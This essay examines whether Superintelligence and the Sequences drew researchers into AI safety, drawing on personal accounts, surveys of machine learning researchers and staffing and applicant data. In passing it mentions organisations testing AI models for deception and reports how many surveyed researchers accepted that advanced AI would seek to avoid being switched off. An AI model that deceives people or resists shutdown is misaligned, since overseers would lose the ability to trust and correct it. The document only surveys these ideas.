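Someone handed Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* during his first week at university in 2015. He later took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work, and in 2023 he founded Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* also describes a person Bergal calls Gabe, who got a copy of *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, as a new student at Harvard. Gabe joined a weekly discussion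 group on the subject, later ran Harvard's AI safety group, and eventually joined OpenAI.

The two books seem to have played much the same part, which suggests that Bostrom's partly filled a role that some book would fill in any year. Ord and Bostrom had 12 mentions each in 2023, which also suggests this, although both Ord and the survey covered many risks besides AI, so the tie might not hold among alignment researchers. If Hobbhahn had started university six years later, he might have received *The Precipice* and credited that instead.

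*The Precipice* had not yet been published in 2015. If *Superintelligence* was almost the only book of its kind, a reader without it would have been left with blog posts and technical papers, and some readers would probably never have looked at those. The lack of alternatives makes the book more likely to have been decisive for Hobbhahn and Casper, but it also makes their accounts a worse guide to how the book would affect a student today.

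Other changes during those years could also have influenced people's choice of career. When Wise looked at AI risk again in 2017, she found more projects than in 2011, including work on AI policy that she found easier to understand. Adam, another of the people Bergal asked, had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but assumed that nobody would build it in his lifetime. He became increasingly convinced that the problem was urgent as language models improved, while he was also making friends in Harvard's AI safety group. A reader of Bostrom in those years would have had the same reasons to worry as Adam, and could easily have credited the book with all of them.

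A text may also bring someone into the field sooner when they would have entered it anyway. One person Bergal quotes in support says that a grant and a fellowship jump-started their career in AI governance, but that they would probably have found their way into it eventually. Soares may be a similar case. He was already looking for the world's most important problem, and if he had missed the Sequences, he could still have heard about AI risk when *Superintelligence* came out the following year.

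## Did the researchers come mainly from machine learning or from other disciplines?

Most of the researchers who credit Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's writing with their choice of career were already studying or working in computing or mathematics when they read it, but very few were doing machine learning. They can be sorted by prior field into three groups: people already doing machine learning or other AI research, people in other kinds of computing or in mathematics, and everyone else.

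Six named researchers credit the Sequences or *Superintelligence* fairly clearly, either with introducing them to the subject or with changing what they worked on.

| Researcher | Text credited | Prior field | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turner | *Superintelligence*, and the Sequences | doctorate in AI | machine learning or AI |
| Soares | the Sequences | software engineering at Google | other computing or maths |
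| Kumar | the Sequences | doctorate in computer science, on formal verification | other computing or maths |
| Emmons | *Superintelligence* | maths and computer science, apparently as an undergraduate | other computing or maths |
| Casper | *Superintelligence* | biology and bioinformatics | elsewhere |
| Hobbhahn | *Superintelligence* | first week at university | none yet |

That makes one person from AI, three from other computing or maths, and one from elsewhere. Hobbhahn doesn't fit any of the groups, because he had only just started university when he got the book.

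### Doubtful cases

Turner is in the AI group because of his doctorate, but his maths and computer science were rusty, and he was some way from being an established machine learning researcher. Kumar could arguably be in the AI group too, since computer scientists have treated theorem proving as part of AI since the 1950s. Casper's bioinformatics was partly computing, so someone who defines computing broadly could count him under it as well, which would leave nobody from outside computing.

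Five other named people give the texts weaker credit:

- Saunders was a computer science student, but his profile says only that he read rationalist material.
- Shlegeris worked at a technology company. Yudkowsky's writing impressed him, but Soares did much of the persuading in person.
- Wentworth was a data scientist, and he credits LessWrong mostly as a place to publish and get funding.
- Shovelain read Yudkowsky's mailing-list posts, apparently before university and certainly before the Sequences.
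- Kidd read LessWrong at school but didn't take the danger to be close until years later.

Data scientists usually train machine learning models, so Wentworth probably belongs with Turner. Shovelain and Kidd had no prior field.

| Group | Clear credit only | With weaker credit added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning or AI | 1 | 2 |
| Other computing or maths | 3 | 5 |
| Elsewhere | 1 | 1 |
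| No prior field yet | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 11 |

Even if Kumar is counted under machine learning and AI, that group accounts for only three of the eleven. The unnamed physics student who read both texts would add one person to "elsewhere". The ranking is therefore fairly secure for these people, but they are far too few to support much of a conclusion about the field. If the five people with clear credit and a prior field were a random sample, the true share from AI could be between about 1 and 72 per cent.

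The field that most recruits came from is not necessarily the one where the texts were most persuasive. Far more people study or work in computing and maths generally than in machine learning, and the gap was even wider when Kumar began reading in 2008, four years before deep learning took off. So although only one of the five was an AI researcher, the texts could have persuaded a larger fraction of the AI researchers who read them than of the programmers who did. Nobody seems to have counted the readers in each group, so we can't tell.

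Casper, Hobbhahn and Saunders all learned machine learning only after the reading they mention. It is reasonable to call them machine learning researchers today, but their current work is a misleading guide to their backgrounds when they did that reading.

### People who were already in machine learning

Among the eleven people Nonlinear interviewed, Perez and Bajgar were doing machine learning when they turned to safety, and neither names Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Perez credits a technical paper. Bajgar grew worried at AI conferences that the field was moving quickly and people were paying little attention to the long-term effects.

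Of the three interviewees who were clearly in machine learning or AI when they became concerned about safety, only Turner credits *Superintelligence*. Perez and Bajgar were persuaded by things they encountered in their work. This makes sense, because a machine learning student reads papers and goes to conferences anyway, while a programmer at a company has little reason to do either and may well first come across AI safety on a blog.

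Bajgar is slightly hard to classify, because he went into machine learning as a result of Wait But Why's article on AI, which drew on Bostrom. He counts as coming from maths if we go by when he first thought AI mattered, but from machine learning if we go by when he first thought it was dangerous.

### Who works in the field?

Figures on staff are easier to find than figures on readers, but they don't distinguish a physicist who joined a laboratory because of Bostrom from one who joined because the work looked interesting.

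All eleven of Nonlinear's interviewees had studied at least one STEM subject at college, most often computer science or maths. Nearly all had also started a doctorate, and three had dropped out of one. Commenters under the interviews doubted that this was typical. One checked the websites of several safety organisations and their researchers' LinkedIn profiles, and counted those who had at least started a doctorate: one in eight at Redwood Research (leaving out recent hires), five in eleven at MIRI, and half at the Alignment Research Center (possibly one person out of two). These figures don't include the subject of the doctorates, so they mainly show that the interviewees were unusually academic.

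An Anthropic employee had also counted the subjects that colleagues had studied. In about 2022, some time before the interviews came out, 12 of the company's 24 technical staff had doctorates. Nine of these were in physics, two in philosophy, one in biology and none in machine learning, although Anthropic had hired two people with machine learning doctorates by the time the employee posted the figures. Among the 12 without doctorates, computer science graduates were the largest group. The others had studied physics, maths, engineering or biology, and one had a high-school equivalency certificate.

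This looks like the opposite of what the named accounts suggest, because all the doctorates came from outside computing and maths. But people may have changed fields in the years since their doctorate. A physicist who finished in 2012 and then trained neural networks for eight years would appear under physics in this count, but under machine learning if we asked what they did just before joining. The employee also warned that Anthropic was unusual and its figures wouldn't generalise well, though they thought the company was typical of a shift towards experimental work.

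In 2026, Anthropic told applicants on its careers page that about half of its technical staff had no prior experience of machine learning, and that about half had doctorates. Prior experience is a better measure of the field people came from than the subject of their degree. But the figures are rounded, they come from an advertisement meant to encourage people without the usual background to apply, and they include many engineers who don't work on alignment. Job titles don't cleanly separate the researchers from everyone else either, because, according to the same page, engineers at Anthropic do a lot of research and are often first authors on papers.

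If about half of a leading AI company's technical staff arrived without machine learning experience, then coming from outside the field is not unusual. Soares's or Casper's background doesn't show that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were especially good at reaching outsiders, because the AI industry was recruiting outsiders too.

### Students and applicants

In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people in or near longtermist work, 68 per cent had studied a STEM subject at undergraduate or graduate level, or 75 per cent with Open Philanthropy's weights. STEM here included biology but not economics. The share was 60 to 70 per cent in the 2019 EA Survey and about 45 per cent among Harvard undergraduates in 2015.

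These respondents were clearly more scientific than students at an elite American university, but not much more so than effective altruists in general. The category is also too broad to distinguish the three groups here. Casper would have fit it both as a biologist, before he read Bostrom, and as a statistician afterwards. Many of the 68 per cent presumably worked on something other than AI.

The company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that more than 55 per cent of them agreed to some extent that alignment should be more multidisciplinary. In comments, respondents suggested bringing in cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, law and philosophy, among other subjects. One complained that computer scientists who don't know much about human nature dominate the field.

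This fits the pattern in the named accounts, where computing is the most common background. But it is a count of opinions, and respondents could want more psychologists even if the field already had plenty. Berg and colleagues also found nearly all their respondents by posting on LessWrong, so the sample probably leans towards people who like the site. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40 per cent had been involved for two years or more. One commenter guessed that the survey had mostly attracted junior people with spare time. The company replied that about 80 per cent had funding for their work and that their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

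MATS has more recent data on people trying to enter the field. It tells applicants that its scholars have a variety of backgrounds, but that applicants should already be familiar with models of AI risk. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. It gives applicants' level of education but not their subject. The share with doctoral-level education rose from 20 to 28 per cent over the four previous cohorts, then apparently fell to 8 per cent in 2026. But the 2026 shares add up to only 75 per cent, so missing answers could explain much of the fall.

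The way MATS scores applicants is more informative. For its experimental track, the programme combines marks for research skills ($R$), technical execution ($T$) and soft skills ($S$) into a total:

$$C = 0.50\,m R + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

The multiplier $m$ is 1 if the applicant has direct experience of the research they want to do, 0.85 if their experience is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. Machine learning engineering makes up 50 per cent of the mark for technical execution, software engineering 30 per cent and maths 20 per cent.

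Suppose a physicist gets full marks for everything, but MATS judges her experience distant. Her total is

$$0.50 \times 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.80,$$

compared with 1 for someone equally good with directly relevant experience. If she also scores nothing for machine learning engineering, she loses another 0.175 and ends up at 0.625. Only about 600 applicants got through this stage, so that could easily decide the matter.

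Scoring people this way may make sense, since the fellows have to do experiments, but it means that the backgrounds of people in the field now partly reflect what selectors want. Even if a book persuaded equal numbers of physicists and machine learning students, we would expect more of the machine learning students to become fellows. Soares had little relevant experience beyond four months of textbooks when MIRI invited him to a workshop, and he might have found it harder to be selected under this formula.

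### How many machine learning researchers had heard of the ideas?

How far the texts had reached into machine learning is also relevant. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and the other five on recommendation. About two-thirds worked in universities.

In this group, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety and 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment (an earlier summary put the second figure at 39 per cent). These figures probably overstate Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's reach, because a researcher could have picked up either term from a colleague or a conference programme. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, were more likely to know the terms, while those in computer vision were less likely to have heard of AI safety.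 Gates's team looked at many such correlations, so some of them are probably due to chance.

Six people mentioned paperclips in the interviews, which is one weak sign of the texts themselves. The team didn't look for such mentions systematically, so the real number may be higher. By 2022, someone could also have heard about the paperclip scenario without opening either text.

Gates also put two arguments to the machine learning researchers that closely resemble central ideas in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Fifty-five people accepted each argument at some point in the conversation. Thirty of those who accepted the first had never heard of AI alignment.

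Accepting the ideas didn't usually mean wanting to work on them. Of 55 people who answered some version of a question about doing alignment research, only 13 showed any interest, even though Gates tended to skip the question with people who had already rejected the arguments. Nearly all of the 13 said they would have to learn more first, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested often thought someone else should solve the problem, or wanted to see examples in existing systems.

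Five or six months later, 82 of the researchers answered a follow-up email. Forty-two said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. None of the 12 was among the 13 who had shown an interest in alignment research. The numbers are small, so this could be partly chance, but it is a good reason not to assume that a machine learning researcher who finds Bostrom convincing will change topic as Turner did, which seems to have been rare.

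These interviews took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the share who have heard of AI alignment is surely higher now.

### A more demanding test

Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Most of the people he contacted were authors at NeurIPS, one of the two conferences Gates had used. He asked how well they knew particular ideas, including instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition, which Bostrom or Yudkowsky named or made popular. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

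| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know it well or fairly well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

(The middle column is what remains after subtracting the other two. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people.)

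This survey's detailed results show that 21 per cent of AI experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract describes this figure as the share who had heard of the idea, and people often quote it that way. But 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, and an unknown number of the other 63 per cent had heard the term without knowing what it meant.

The figures for ordinary machine learning researchers are probably somewhat lower. About 9 per cent of the sample were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship in Cambridge, and they knew these terms much better than the others did. Among the academics, 70 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 80 per cent of coherent extrapolated volition. Only about one in ten people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

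I would still be careful about reading this as the share who hadn't read *Superintelligence*, since someone who read it in 2015 might remember the argument and forget the name. The respondents were also hazy about specialist terms in their own subject. 43 per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in the theory of machine learning. And 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, far more than the 21 per cent who knew instrumental convergence well. Most of them must have got the idea from somewhere else or thought of it themselves.

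Respondents who knew the term were a little less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. That may be right, but people who worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, and the safety researchers in the sample would alone produce some of the correlation.

He also ran a small experiment that more directly tested whether a text can change an expert's mind. Each respondent read one of four short pieces, assigned at random, and rated nine statements about AI before and after. The pieces were an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy; part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic forecast of rapid progress; and, for comparison, a magazine article that avoided existential risk. Respondents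 became very slightly more concerned on average, but only 87 got past this stage, or about 22 for each piece, which was too few to distinguish the change from chance.

So a few minutes of reading seems to have little effect on people who already know machine learning. This doesn't tell us much about the effect of reading all 352 pages of Bostrom's book, especially if Turner was right that much of its value came from the time he spent on it.

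### A data scientist who was not convinced

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist in Finland who volunteers for effective altruism, has described reading *Superintelligence* with a background in machine learning. She had a master's degree in computer science, specialising in algorithms and machine learning, and had worked as an AI developer since 2018. A philosophy student recommended the book to her in 2019. She borrowed it from the library, found it boring and gave up. She finished it on a second attempt in 2021, and wrote to friends that some of it was so weird that she now took AI risk "way less seriously".

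She complained that Bostrom seemed to assume technology has essentially no limits, that he didn't define the variables in some of his formulas, and that one proposal involved guessing at the values of AIs built by aliens in other universes. But she thought he explained well why the obvious safeguards are harder to build than they look. The AI she knew from work depended on having the right training data and often didn't do very much, and for a while she suspected that effective altruists were using the word "AI" for something else entirely.

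*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* didn't impress her either. When she read it in 2019, it seemed to list good practices that anyone in machine learning already knew, and she expected industry to sort them out for its own reasons. Turner got his first research idea from the same paper. He was looking for a way into the subject, while she still needed a reason to care about it, and this may explain more of the difference in their reactions than their technical knowledge does.

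She liked Russell's *Human Compatible* much better, because it was clearly written, dealt with present-day systems and used equations that "were actually math". A friend of hers who researched algorithms similarly thought *Superintelligence* "a bit nuts" and Russell clearly not a madman, but he still decided to stay out of AI. Russell's excerpt was also the best received of the four pieces in Field's experiment. This fits Gates's finding, cited by Field, that machine learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material.

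A distinction from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt may help explain this. In a passage that Field quotes, he contrasts an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from the faults of existing systems, with a philosophy approach, which starts from very advanced systems and uses thought experiments about things no current system could do. *Superintelligence* is a good example of the philosophy approach. Soares and Kumar, who worked on logic and proofs, were probably more comfortable with idealised systems than someone whose work involved trying to find enough Finnish text to train a model.

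### What she found when she asked around

Hyvärinen then joined an online introductory course on AI safety that had hundreds of participants and was run by effective altruists in Cambridge. She wanted to know what had convinced people who, like her, had known machine learning first, so she looked through the introductions on the course's message board and wrote to five people.

Three of them replied that they had worked on data science or machine learning before AI safety. They had first heard of it in different places, including 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, but all three named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence. This surprised her, given her own reaction to the book, and she wondered whether it might be a good introduction after all.

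Of the other two, one never answered. The other answered, but Hyvärinen left him out because she understood that he had become interested in AI safety before machine learning. He later commented under her account that he had studied computer science and a little academic AI beforehand, though he had no professional experience. He hadn't mentioned *Superintelligence* in his reply, but he had read it several years earlier and had a generally good opinion of it. Hyvärinen told him she could have counted him if she had known about the academic AI, which would have made the result four out of four if the book had influenced him and three out of four if it hadn't.

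This is the best direct evidence that Bostrom's book persuaded people who were already in machine learning, but it is very weak. Even if the three were a random sample of such people on the course, the true share naming the book could be as low as 29 per cent. They weren't a random sample, because she could write only to people who had introduced themselves, and she thought others with the right background probably hadn't.

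The larger problem is that everyone she asked had signed up for a course on AI safety. Machine learning professionals who had read *Superintelligence* and found it silly would mostly not have been there. Hyvärinen was an exception, because she was already heavily involved in effective altruism and felt she ought to have an opinion. The answers show that the book mattered to some machine learning people who became interested in safety, but not how machine learning people usually react to it.

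She had also asked her local group in Finland what they had read before they were convinced. The most common answer was that they had always thought the subject was important and interesting, and had started reading for that reason. Almost everyone in the original group had studied computer science. If their memories are right, these readers may have been drawn to the texts because they already agreed with them, and their technical background may have mattered little.

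### Senior researchers

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the most famous machine learning researchers to have warned about AI, both argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Their conclusion is similar to Bostrom's, but there is some reason to doubt that he persuaded Bengio. Bengio's objection in the debates around *Superintelligence* shows that he already knew of the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2014 or 2015 and wasn't persuaded by it. If he has changed his mind about that, the cause was probably something that happened later, and progress in machine learning is at least as likely a cause as a book he had known about for years.
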